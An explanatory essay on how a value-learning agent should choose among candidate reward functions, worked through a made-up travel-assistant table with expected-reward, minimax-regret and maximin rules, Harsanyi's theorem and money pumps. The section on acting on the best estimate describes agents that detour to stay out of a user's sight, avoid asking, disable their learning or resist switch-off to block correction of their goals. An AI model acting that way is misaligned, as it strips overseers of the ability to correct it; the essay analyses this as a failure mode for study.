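# Reward uncertainty in value learning: how an agent should choose when it does not know which reward function is right

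## What does the agent not know, and why does it need a rule for choosing?

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies machines which infer their goals from people, by watching what they do or asking for feedback, instead of receiving a finished goal from a programmer. Researchers study this approach because goals are hard to write down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the stock example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for the dust it picks up, and so can do well by spitting the dust out and picking it up again. A machine that learns its goal from people may avoid this problem, but what people do and say almost never singles out one goal. The machine ends up with several candidate goals that recommend different actions, a condition researchers call reward uncertainty. It then needs a way to choose what to do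 while the candidates disagree, and further data may not provide one.

A reward function is a rule that gives each course of events a number measuring how good it is. Most technical work builds this number up step by step. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the rule assigns a reward, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. This set-up is a Markov decision process. The return of a course of events ω under a reward function r is the sum of the rewards at every step, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write as G(ω; r) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

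A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. Some papers define it more narrowly, so that the agent's action depends only on the present state. We need the wider definition here because an agent that learns has to act differently depending on what it has learned. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also use it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). A policy can lead to different courses of events, so its return is the average of their returns, weighted by probability.

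Value learning means inferring which reward function the agent should serve. The online series *Value Learning* uses "ambitious" only for the version that aims at the correct utility function, a full measure of what is good. If several candidates remain, the agent may hold a credence in each, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences in rival candidates add up to 1.

Suppose a travel assistant books trips for one user, whom it has observed for some months. It has two candidate reward functions, R_cheap, which rewards low fares, and R_fast, which rewards short journeys. It gives credence 0.45 to R_cheap and 0.55 to R_fast. For the next trip it can follow one of four policies, each a complete plan that includes what to do if a train is sold out or a flight is cancelled.

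| Policy | Return under R_cheap (credence 0.45) | Return under R_fast (credence 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| A (night coach) | 10 | 0 |
| B (direct flight) | 0 | 6 |
| C (ordinary train) | 6 | 3 |
| D (express train) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Every number in the table is made up. We also assume that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other. R_cheap ranks the policies A, C, D, B from best to worst, and R_fast ranks them in the reverse order.

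### Why watching people leaves several candidates

Suppose the assistant has seen only short trips, on which the cheapest ticket was also the quickest. R_cheap and R_fast then predict the same bookings, so the assistant cannot tell them apart however many such bookings it sees. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general case by treating each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward function. If the user says she liked the train journey at least as much as the coach journey, this rules out every reward function that gives the train the lower return. The reward functions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set, and they are all equally plausible. More feedback can shrink the set, but the uncertainty ends only when one reward function remains, and the feedback needed for that may not be available.

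A goal that somebody writes down has the same weakness. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She has in mind ground with grass and dirt paths, writes a reward function that works there, and never thinks of lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour on lava-free ground. Her having written the second is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose to treat the written reward function as an observation about the intended one. In their model, the probability that a designer whose true reward function is R* writes down R′ is proportional to

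exp(β × average R*-return of the behaviour that R′ produces in the training environment),

where a higher β stands for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and yields a credence for each candidate R*. Alice's robot then has some credence in reward functions that penalise lava and some in reward functions that do not, which is roughly what an outsider who read her code would have.

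Observing people in more varied conditions can, at least in principle, resolve ambiguities of this sort. The assistant could learn a good deal from one long trip on which the cheapest option was not the fastest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more varied observations may not resolve. To infer what a person wants from what she does, an observer needs some account of how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this account a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner includes all her skill, laziness and bias. The observer sees only the policy. To isolate the difficulty, they assume the observer knows that policy and the environment perfectly, so that further observation could teach it nothing, and then ask which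 pairs (p, R) would produce that policy.

The behaviour puts no restriction on R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return that policy. Suppose the user always books the direct flight, whatever it costs. She may like speed and choose well. She may like thrift but have a planner that picks the worst option by her own standard. Or she may care about neither and book direct flights out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings for the rest of her life, but an assistant would need to help her differently under each.

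The perverse account can fit anyone's behaviour. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that produces from any reward function R the behaviour p produces from −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), so the behaviour is the same even though every preference is reversed.

When several hypotheses fit the data, statisticians usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Changing signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Some absurd pairs are also about as simple as any that fit. One combines a planner that always returns the observed policy with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives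 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Given the policy, either pair takes only a few lines of code to write. Any pair that fits must itself determine the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the programs for these two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less convincingly, that the account a sensible observer would endorse is more complex than the silly ones. Their reasons are that human bias is intricate (an anchoring effect that is stronger for chocolate than for wine takes extra numbers to describe), that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and within one person, and that past attempts to find a simple recipe have failed. But human behaviour is intricate too, and an intricate account might still be the shortest way to generate it. They offer the claim only as a conjecture, and the argument from the change of sign holds without it. Even if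 the sensible account were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be about equally simple, so the agent could not use simplicity to choose between serving the user and thwarting her.

To decide between reward functions, the learner needs an assumption about people that it cannot get from observing their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Existing systems commonly assume that people are noisily rational: they take an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so good actions are frequent and bad ones rare. This fits a fair amount of data, but it fails where mistakes are systematic, because the learner then treats a repeated mistake as a preference. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A learner can use these shared assumptions, but any errors in them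 will affect its credences. The assistant's credences of 0.45 and 0.55 come partly from the user's bookings and partly from an assumption about how she makes them.

### What complete ignorance would cost

A learner that refused all such assumptions could rule nothing out. How badly might it do? The usual measure is regret, the shortfall of a policy's return from the best return available under the same reward function. The night coach has a regret of 6 under R_fast, because the flight would have earned 6 and the coach earns 0. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret for agents whose observed rewards may be wrong in any way at all, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an agent that knows nothing about the human reward function. Whatever policy π the agent follows,

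max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

Under some reward function, the agent's policy is at least half as bad as the worst case across all the policies it could have followed and all the reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, which gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the original gives r (rewards lie between 0 and 1). The agent's evidence is the same in both cases, so it behaves the same in both. Over t steps, a policy that gets a return of G under the original gets t − G under the mirror image. If M and m are the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under the original, the policy's regret under the original is M − G. Under the mirror image, the highest possible return is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m for every policy, so the larger one is at least (M − m)/2.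 Choosing the reward function with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two candidate reward functions, each of which rewards only a different one of the states. No policy has a better worst case than alternating between the states. If the agent values the future as much as the present, alternating loses half of the attainable value under either reward function.

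The travel assistant can do better than this. Its worst policy is B, which has a regret of 10 under R_cheap. Half of that is 5, yet C's regret is never more than 4. The theorem does not apply here because R_fast reverses the order of R_cheap but uses different numbers, so it is not an exact mirror image. If it were, A, B, C and D would earn 0, 10, 4 and 6.5 under it, C's largest regret would rise to 6, and no policy would have a largest regret below 5.

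Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, and so do Armstrong and Mindermann, since it describes a learner that rules nothing out. The result does not predict how systems that start with sensible assumptions will perform, but it does show that their safety depends on those assumptions. The assistant's possible losses are moderate because its list of candidate reward functions is short, and the list is short because somebody assumed that she cares about price or speed and not, say, about missing her connections.

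### Why acting on the best estimate fails

An agent could simply pick the most likely candidate, optimize for it, and switch to another if the evidence changes. Much existing practice follows this approach or a cruder one. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and plan as if it were the true reward function, without estimating how bad a wrong choice could be.

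Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that uncertainty about reward arises when engineers train a reward model or use a language model as the judge. The paper describes a toy task with several conflicting reward functions of unequal weight. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which shifts a policy towards actions that earned more reward, converged on the most heavily weighted functions. A stronger push towards varied actions made the policy cover more of the functions, but it also gave probability to many actions that were not the best under any of them.

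The problem gets worse when the agent learns while it acts. A post on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, describes a robot that has to deliver an item. The robot gives 60% credence to the user wanting it at home and 40% to her wanting it at the office. It maximizes the likelier reward function, so it heads for her home. One route passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch. If she saw the robot and wanted the item at the office, she would say so, and the robot would correctly change its destination. But the reward function it maximizes now gives no value to an office delivery, so a robot that predicts it would respond this way will take a long detour to stay out of her sight.

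The same calculation applies to the travel assistant. R_fast is more likely, so the assistant plans B and expects a return of 6. If it first asked the user what she prefers, she would say with probability 0.45 that she cares about price. The assistant would then switch to A, which earns 0 under R_fast. Measured by R_fast alone, asking lowers the expected return from 6 to 0.55 × 6, or 3.3, so the assistant would give up as much as 2.7 points to avoid asking.

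An update will change which reward function the agent serves. The agent's later actions will then be worse by the standard of its present reward function, so a plan that blocks the update scores higher than one that allows it. The agent has the same reason to disable the part of itself that learns. None of this requires malice or a built-in drive for survival. The agent's behavior looks odd from outside, because it treats a change it already expects in its estimate as an obstacle, although the change would come from better information about what it is trying to estimate.

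An agent that does not foresee its own updates will not avoid them, but it will not seek them out either, and the Arbital post adds that such an agent may go round in circles and achieve nothing. The post does not treat the difficulty as fatal to value learning. A robot could learn that users disapprove of being avoided, just as it learns where they want their parcels. Or it could treat what is valuable as an ordinary question of fact, on which its future observations will bear, and plan accordingly. This second repair requires the agent to consider all the candidate reward functions while it plans. Averaging them once with today's credences and then treating the average as fixed would not be enough, because an update would overturn that average as it would any other present goal. The agent therefore needs a way to get from several reward functions to a single decision.

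### Four rules and four answers

A choice rule is a procedure that picks one or more policies from any set on offer, given the candidate reward functions. It should never pick a policy if another on offer does at least as well under every candidate and better under some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions where the evidence leaves several theories open, reports a consensus among decision theorists on this requirement and identifies the choice among the remaining options as the hard part. In the travel table, all four policies remain because, for any two of them, each beats the other under one of the reward functions.

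An agent that follows the most probable reward function uses only the R_fast column, because R_fast has probability 0.55 and R_cheap has 0.45, and it picks B. It ignores the rewards under R_cheap, so it would still pick B if the coach earned 1,000 there.

The expected-reward rule picks the policy with the highest return averaged over the candidates by credence. For A the average is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0 = 4.5, and for C it is 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 3 = 4.35. D comes to 3.5 and B to 3.3, so the rule picks A, but only by a small margin. A and C tie at a credence of 3/7 in R_cheap, about 0.43, and just below that C wins. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean of the reward functions. In the table, the two candidates combine into the single reward function 0.45 × R_cheap + 0.55 × R_fast, and an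 agent certain of that function would make the same choice as the uncertain assistant. The paper describes the method as simple but criticises it for disregarding the uncertainty, which here means accepting a 55% chance of a booking that earns no reward.

A policy's regret under one reward function is how far its return falls short of the best available return. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret over all the candidate reward functions is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012) define the rule this way in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* and trace it to the statistician Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The rule selects C, whose largest regret is 4, so whichever candidate is right, no other policy would have beaten C by more than 4. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026)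 applies the same measure where the agent may also be unsure how the world responds to its actions.

Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across the candidate reward functions, regardless of shortfalls. Here that is D, which earns 3.5 under every candidate. The worst-case return is 3 for C and 0 for both A and B.

| Policy | Expected return | Regret under R_cheap | Regret under R_fast | Largest regret | Worst return |
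|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4.5** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3.3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4.35 | 4 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| D | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | **3.5** |

People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that the two yield the same choice only in special cases. For example, maximin ranks D above C because D's worst case is half a point better. Minimax regret ranks C above D because D gives up 6.5 points if price is what matters, against 4 for C. Regan and Boutilier think minimax regret is more sensible, because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function.

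The four answers assume that the assistant must choose a single policy, because choosing between policies at random would add more options. The data and credences don't determine which rule to use, since all four rules use the same bookings, candidates and table. More evidence would make only some of the rules agree. If the credence in R_fast rose to 0.99, the expected-reward rule would also pick B, but minimax regret and maximin would still pick C and D, respectively, until the assistant ruled out R_cheap entirely.

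Whether that stubbornness is a fault depends on how well founded the credences are. Lazzati and Metelli use a worst-case rule because their setting provides a feasible set of reward functions but no probabilities over it. An assistant with well-founded credences would discard information by using the same rule. But if its credences rest on a doubtful view of how the user makes her bookings, an average computed from them to two decimal places is more precise than the assistant's knowledge justifies.

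Maximising an average and minimising regret also produce different results in trained systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn to pursue a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The paper proves that an agent that approximately maximises expected value may still pursue the proxy, whereas one that approximately minimises its largest expected regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, standard training for average value led agents to pursue the proxy. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy they were designed to find. These experiments average over training environments rather than candidate reward functions, so the result applies to the travel table only by analogy, but it is still evidence that the choice of rule is more than a matter of taste.

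Justifying one rule over another requires something beyond the table, and much of the literature uses coherence. A rule is coherent if its choices from different sets of options fit together, so a single choice cannot be incoherent on its own. For example, a traveller who takes the coach over the train, the train over the flight, and the flight over the coach is choosing incoherently, whatever her tastes are. Decision theorists state the conditions for coherence as axioms, such as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and a rule is coherent relative to a list of axioms if its choices satisfy all of them. A coherent rule can still serve a reward function that the user would reject.

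## Do coherence axioms force the agent to average over reward functions?

The best-known coherence axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s in their book on the theory of games. The axioms apply to prospects. A prospect assigns a probability to each of several possible courses of events, so every policy produces one. If P and Q are prospects and p is a number between 0 and 1, then pP + (1 − p)Q is the prospect of getting P with probability p and Q otherwise. We write P ≿ Q if the agent finds P at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q if it finds P better, and P ∼ Q if it finds them equally good. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms in essentially this form:

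- Completeness: for all P and Q, P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P.
- Transitivity: if P ≿ Q and Q ≿ S, then P ≿ S.
- Independence: for all P, Q and S, and every p strictly between 0 and 1, P ≿ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)S ≿ pQ + (1 − p)S.
- Continuity: if P ≿ Q ≿ S, then pP + (1 − p)S ∼ Q for some p from 0 to 1.

Completeness requires the agent to compare any two prospects, though it may find them equally good. Some theories do without this axiom. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. To see what independence requires, suppose the user prefers the train to the coach and is offered two vouchers that depend on a coin toss. Both give her the flight on heads, but on tails one gives her the train and the other the coach. Independence requires her to prefer the voucher with the train, because the vouchers differ only on tails. Continuity means that if a prospect ranks between two others, some gamble on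 those two is exactly as good as it is. No outcome can then be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it would make a gamble worse than the middle prospect.

An agent's ranking obeys all four axioms if and only if it ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function u, which gives each course of events a number. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof. By continuity, each course of events is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and we can use the probability of the best in that gamble as its utility. Independence then lets us replace every course of events in a prospect with its equivalent gamble. The prospect reduces to a single gamble between best and worst, and the probability of the best is the prospect's expected utility. This method gives the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We could choose any other two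 numbers, as long as the best gets the higher one, so the ranking determines u only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

So far nothing connects u with the candidate reward functions, so an assistant that always booked the slowest and most expensive trip could satisfy all four axioms.

### Harsanyi's theorem, with reward functions in place of people

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem connecting the axioms to weighted sums of utilities, for a society and its members. Suppose that the preferences of the society and of every member obey the axioms, and that the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Then the society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. According to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Harsanyi's original proof contains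 a mistake. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) describes the problem more mildly, as unnecessary implicit assumptions, and proves the theorem without them.

Now put reward functions in the place of the members and the agent in the place of the society. A reward function ranks prospects by expected return, so its ranking obeys the axioms automatically. Economists call the remaining condition the Pareto condition. If one policy does at least as well as another under every candidate reward function, the agent must find it at least as good, and if it also does better under some candidate, the agent must find it better. An agent that meets this condition and the four axioms ranks each policy π by

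V(π) = w₁ × G₁(π) + … + wₙ × Gₙ(π) + c,

where Gᵢ(π) is the policy's return under candidate i, c is a constant and all the weights are positive.

The theorem suits reward functions better than people in one respect. It assumes a single set of probabilities for everyone, but people often disagree about what is likely, as Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Candidate reward functions have no beliefs, so the agent can use its own probabilities for all of them.

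With two candidate reward functions, we can draw the proof. We plot each policy as a point, with its return under R_cheap on the horizontal axis and its return under R_fast on the vertical axis, so A is (10, 0) and B is (0, 6). Two policies at the same point are equally good under both reward functions, so the Pareto condition makes the agent indifferent between them. The agent's preferences between policies therefore depend only on their points. Choosing between two policies at random gives a point on the line segment between their points.

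If the agent finds two points equally good, then by independence it also finds them equally good after each is mixed, in the same proportions, with any third point. The two mixtures lie on a line parallel to the line through the original points, so the agent's indifference curves are straight and parallel. The agent therefore ranks points by a weighted sum of their two coordinates. Both weights are positive because, by the Pareto condition, increasing either coordinate alone is always an improvement.

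For any number of candidates, Hänni writes each utility function as a vector with one entry for each course of events. If the agent's vector were not a combination of the candidates' vectors and a constant, some part of it would be perpendicular to all of them. Shifting a little probability in the direction of that part would raise the agent's utility without changing the return under any candidate. This would contradict the requirement that the agent be indifferent whenever all the candidates are. Indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights, because an agent that maximised minus the sum of the candidates' returns would also meet this requirement. The stronger Pareto condition is needed to exclude such an agent.

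*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a pair of gambles to explain why the returns should add up, and we can adapt them to the travel table. One coin toss gives returns of (6, 3) or (0, 0), and another gives (6, 0) or (0, 3). Both have expected returns of (3, 1.5), so the agent must find them equally good, even though the first earns something under both reward functions or neither and the second always earns something under exactly one. Since the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, the utility of (6, 3) plus that of (0, 0) must equal the utility of (6, 0) plus that of (0, 3). If we set the utility of (0, 0) to zero, the utility of (6, 3) is the sum of the utilities of (6, 0) and (0, 3).

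This indifference is questionable when the coordinates belong to two people, because one of the coins guarantees that one person gains while the other gets nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects, and others who reject independence. The objection has less force for the travel assistant, whose candidate reward functions are guesses about one user. At most one guess is right, and a score of zero on a wrong guess is unfair to nobody. The objection would regain its force if R_cheap and R_fast described two travellers who share a booking.

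Real systems will satisfy the Pareto condition only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if an agent's violations of the condition stay within a fixed bound, its utility function is within half that bound of a weighted sum.

The theorem does not fix the weights. It does not involve credences, so weighting R_cheap by 0.45 and R_fast by 0.55 needs a further argument, which must also settle how to compare the scales of the two functions. But some conclusions hold for any weights. Let w be the weight on R_cheap and 1 − w the weight on R_fast. B is best if w is below 1/3, C if w is between 1/3 and 3/7, and A if w is higher. D is never best. An assistant that picked A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 would get expected rewards of (4, 3.6), which beats D's (3.5, 3.5) under both reward functions. So an agent that meets the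 theorem's conditions and may randomise will turn down D, the express train, whatever it believes about the user.

### What the other rules violate

Maximin picked D, so it must break one of the conditions, and it breaks independence. It prefers D to A because D's worst return is 3.5 and A's is 0. If a fair coin decides between each option and B, the mixture with A earns (5, 3) and the mixture with D earns (1.75, 4.75). The worst returns are now 3 and 1.75, so maximin prefers the mixture with A. The preference reverses because B does well exactly where A does badly. Somebody who likes hedging may see nothing wrong with that, but it means that the value of A depends on what would have happened had the coin landed the other way.

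Minimax regret picked C. Now suppose the airline adds a much faster flight, E, with a return of 0 under R_cheap and 12 under R_fast. The best return under R_fast rises from 6 to 12, so C's largest regret rises from 4 to 9 and D's from 6.5 to 8.5. E has a regret of 10 under R_cheap. Minimax regret therefore switches from C to D, even though the only new option is E, which it does not choose. An agent with a single ranking of prospects would rank C and D the same way whatever else was on offer, so minimax regret does not provide such a ranking.

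The problem remains even if the list of options stays fixed. With the original four options, the rule prefers C to A, because C's largest regret is 4 and A's is 6. If each is mixed half and half with B, the preference reverses. The mixture with C returns (3, 4.5) and has a largest regret of 7, while the mixture with A returns (5, 3) and has a largest regret of 5, so the rule prefers the mixture with A.

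Peitler and Schlag doubt that a good ranking of two options must be independent of what else is on the menu. In their example, from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest declines the last apple but would take one if there were two. The guest is being reasonable, but taking the last apple and taking one of two are different courses of events, so a reward function can give them different numbers. Adding E to the menu does not change what happens to a user who boards the train, so the example gives only weak support to minimax regret. A defender of the rule would have to argue that missing a very fast flight is itself a loss, in addition to the slower journey. Peitler and Schlag keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for each menu and let only the weights vary between menus.

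An agent that follows the most probable reward function obeys all four axioms, because it maximises expected return under R_fast, but it violates the Pareto condition. If a discount raised flight B's returns from (0, 6) to (2, 6), the agent would rank the two offers equally and might turn the discount down. In the terms of Harsanyi's theorem, it gives R_cheap a weight of zero. If the agent used R_cheap to break ties under R_fast, it would accept the discount but violate continuity. It would rank (2, 6) above (0, 6), and (0, 6) above (0, 0), yet any gamble between (2, 6) and (0, 0) with any chance of (0, 0) would have an expected return below 6 under R_fast and so rank below (0, 6).

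Engineers often instead maximise one reward function while keeping the return under another above some floor. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that such constrained goals can violate independence and continuity. The same happens in the travel table if the assistant must maximise R_cheap among the policies that earn at least 3 under R_fast. It prefers C to A, because A misses the floor. If each is mixed half and half with B, both mixtures clear the floor and the one with A earns more under R_cheap, 5 against 3, so the preference reverses and independence fails. The assistant also ranks C above B and B above A, so continuity requires some gamble between C and A to be exactly as good as B. No such gamble exists, because any chance of A makes the gamble miss the floor.

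### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Suppose the agent accepts the axioms and the Pareto condition and uses its credences as weights. It then follows the expected-reward rule and so plans with the mean of the candidates, because the order of averaging makes no difference. If a policy leads to a course of events ω with some probability, then

Σᵢ wᵢ × E[G(ω; rᵢ)] = E[Σᵢ wᵢ × G(ω; rᵢ)] = E[G(ω; Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ)],

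where E is the average over courses of events. The last step holds because a return is a sum of rewards, so we can combine the candidates at each step before adding up.

If the uncertain assistant will never receive more evidence, it ranks every policy and gamble the same way as an assistant that is certain of the averaged reward function, so we could not tell from their choices which one is uncertain. If being switched off would lower the expected return, both have the same reason to avoid it.

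Uncertainty therefore doesn't make an averaging agent cautious, and it can even have no visible effect on the agent's behavior. An agent that gave credence one half to a reward function and one half to its negative would average them to zero and act as if all outcomes were equally good.

The equivalence holds only if the agent has nothing more to learn. If a later answer from the user could shift the agent's credences, the agent can plan to act differently depending on the answer, and no average fixed in advance captures the value of such a plan. Any benefit an averaging agent gets from reward uncertainty must therefore come from its ability to adapt its actions to what it learns.

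### Money pumps and their critics

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent which violates them will accept a series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, that leaves it worse off for certain. For example, a traveller might prefer the coach to the train, the train to the flight, and the flight to the coach. If she holds a coach ticket, a broker can charge her a small fee to exchange it for a flight ticket, another fee to exchange that for a train ticket, and a third to exchange that for a coach ticket. She prefers each new ticket to the one she gives up, but she ends up with the ticket she started with and less money.

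Maximin violates independence, which can lead an agent to accept a losing series of trades. Suppose a coin toss will decide the user's trip. On heads she takes flight B. On tails the assistant, which uses maximin, chooses between A and D, and it currently has D reserved. Before the toss, a broker offers to replace D with A for a fee worth half a point under either reward function. The swap would raise the plan's worst expected return from 1.75 to 2.5 after the fee, so the assistant accepts. The coin lands tails, and the broker offers to change A back to D for another half point. The worst return would be 2.5 with D and −0.5 with A, so the assistant accepts again. It ends up with D minus a full point. Had the coin landed heads, it would have had B minus half a point. Refusing both offers would have left it better off on either toss, under both R_cheap and R_fast.

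An assistant that foresaw it would switch back to D would refuse the first offer and pay nothing. But it would then keep a plan whose worst return is 1.75 even though it considers another plan better, and it would pay someone to stop it from switching back.

Defenders of resolute choice suggest a different way out. A resolute agent selects the best complete plan at the start and carries it out, even if a fresh comparison halfway through would favour something else. The resolute assistant accepts the first offer and declines the second, which stops the money pump. But after tails it takes A, with a worst return of 0, over D, only because the coin could have landed heads. Bowling and colleagues formulate an axiom against this, called sequential consistency, which requires that what the agent does after some history not depend on alternative pasts that never happened. Independence implies sequential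 consistency, and they consider sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence itself. A defender of resolute choice will still reject it, arguing that we should assess the plan as a whole. I see no neutral way to settle this disagreement, and for an artificial agent it is partly a design choice, since engineers can build a system that commits to its policy.

Resolute agents don't escape averaging entirely. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* presents a result, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong, that requires none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The result assumes that the agent selects a complete policy once and may choose at random between policies, so the achievable combinations of expected returns form a convex region. If no other policy does at least as well under every reward function and better under some, then the selected policy maximises a weighted sum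 of the returns, with non-negative weights. These weights come from the slope of a straight line that touches the region at the selected policy's point.

If the assistant may randomise, maximin's choice maximises some weighted sum of the reward functions, but the weights can change with the available options. With the original options, maximin no longer selects D. It selects C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of 4 under each function. This is also a best choice for an agent that gives R_cheap a weight of 1/3 and R_fast a weight of 2/3, although that agent would be indifferent between the mixture, B alone and C alone. Adding the fast flight E changes maximin's choice to a mixture of A and E, which has an expected reward of about 5.45 under each function and is a best choice for weights of 6/11 and 5/11. Commenters on the post raised the general objection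 that a procedure that never wastes anything may need different weights for different sets of options, so it need not be equivalent to maximising any one weighted sum.

Whether an AI system will obey the axioms is a separate question from whether it should. Behaviour alone can hardly show that a system violates them, because some reward function, however absurd, fits whatever an agent does. Even the traveller who pays to end up where she began may simply enjoy trading tickets. The prediction that advanced systems will be coherent therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit the reward functions they could have. The list of candidates sets this limit for the travel assistant. It contains only R_cheap and R_fast, so the assistant can't justify choosing D by a taste for express trains. Choosing D when it could randomise between A and B is a mistake under any weights on those two reward functions.

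The argument from exploitation to expected utility has a further gap. An agent loses money only to the money pumps it meets, so it could avoid exploitation by dealing with honest people or by recognising a suspicious series of trades. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites a critique by Bales (2023) of arguments that AI agents will maximise expected utility, and adds further doubts. Nothing in current designs such as the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, obviously corresponds to expected utility maximisation, and exact maximisation requires more computation than a real machine can perform. Designers may also want a system to share the risk attitudes of the people it serves, many of whom give extra weight to bad outcomes. Theories that allow this relax the independence axiom. Their drawback for value learning is that an agent that follows them will sometimes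 refuse free information because it might be misled.

### When the average is no longer an ordinary reward function

Like the two reward functions it came from, the averaged reward function in the travel example gives a number to each step, and the agent adds these numbers up. The four axioms alone don't guarantee that an averaged reward function will have this simple form.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that an agent can pursue any goal by maximising a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues asked which goals this holds for. They represent a goal as a ranking of prospects over finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the ranking obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists in a trivial sense, because we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on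 the whole history, and a real agent may lack the memory to compute it. Most learning systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For a Markov reward the ranking has to satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·P for the prospect in which step t happens and then P follows. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all P and Q,

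[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·P) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] Q ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·Q) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] P.

In words, putting the same step in front of P and Q multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1 and t is an hour's wait at the station, a user who faces equal chances of a coach trip and a flight does not mind which of them the wait precedes. The five axioms hold if and only if some utility function satisfies

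u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and later history h. The number γ(t) is the discount factor, which measures how much less a reward counts for coming one step later.

Some reasonable goals violate the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to weaken or cancel a preference between later ones but not to reverse it. For example, a user may want to travel out and back by different means, without caring which comes first. She prefers to return by air if she went out by coach, and by coach if she flew out, so the outward journey reverses her preference. Engineers can remove the violation by recording the outward journey in the state.

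Pitis found that averaging can create this problem even if each candidate satisfies all five axioms. He considers an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 that day and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its rewards lose value slowly with delay. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

| Plan | Total value today |
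|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

By the agent's calculation, the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it repeats the calculation with the same weights and gets the same answer, so it plays again. The same thing happens the day after, and the agent ends up following the worst plan in the table.

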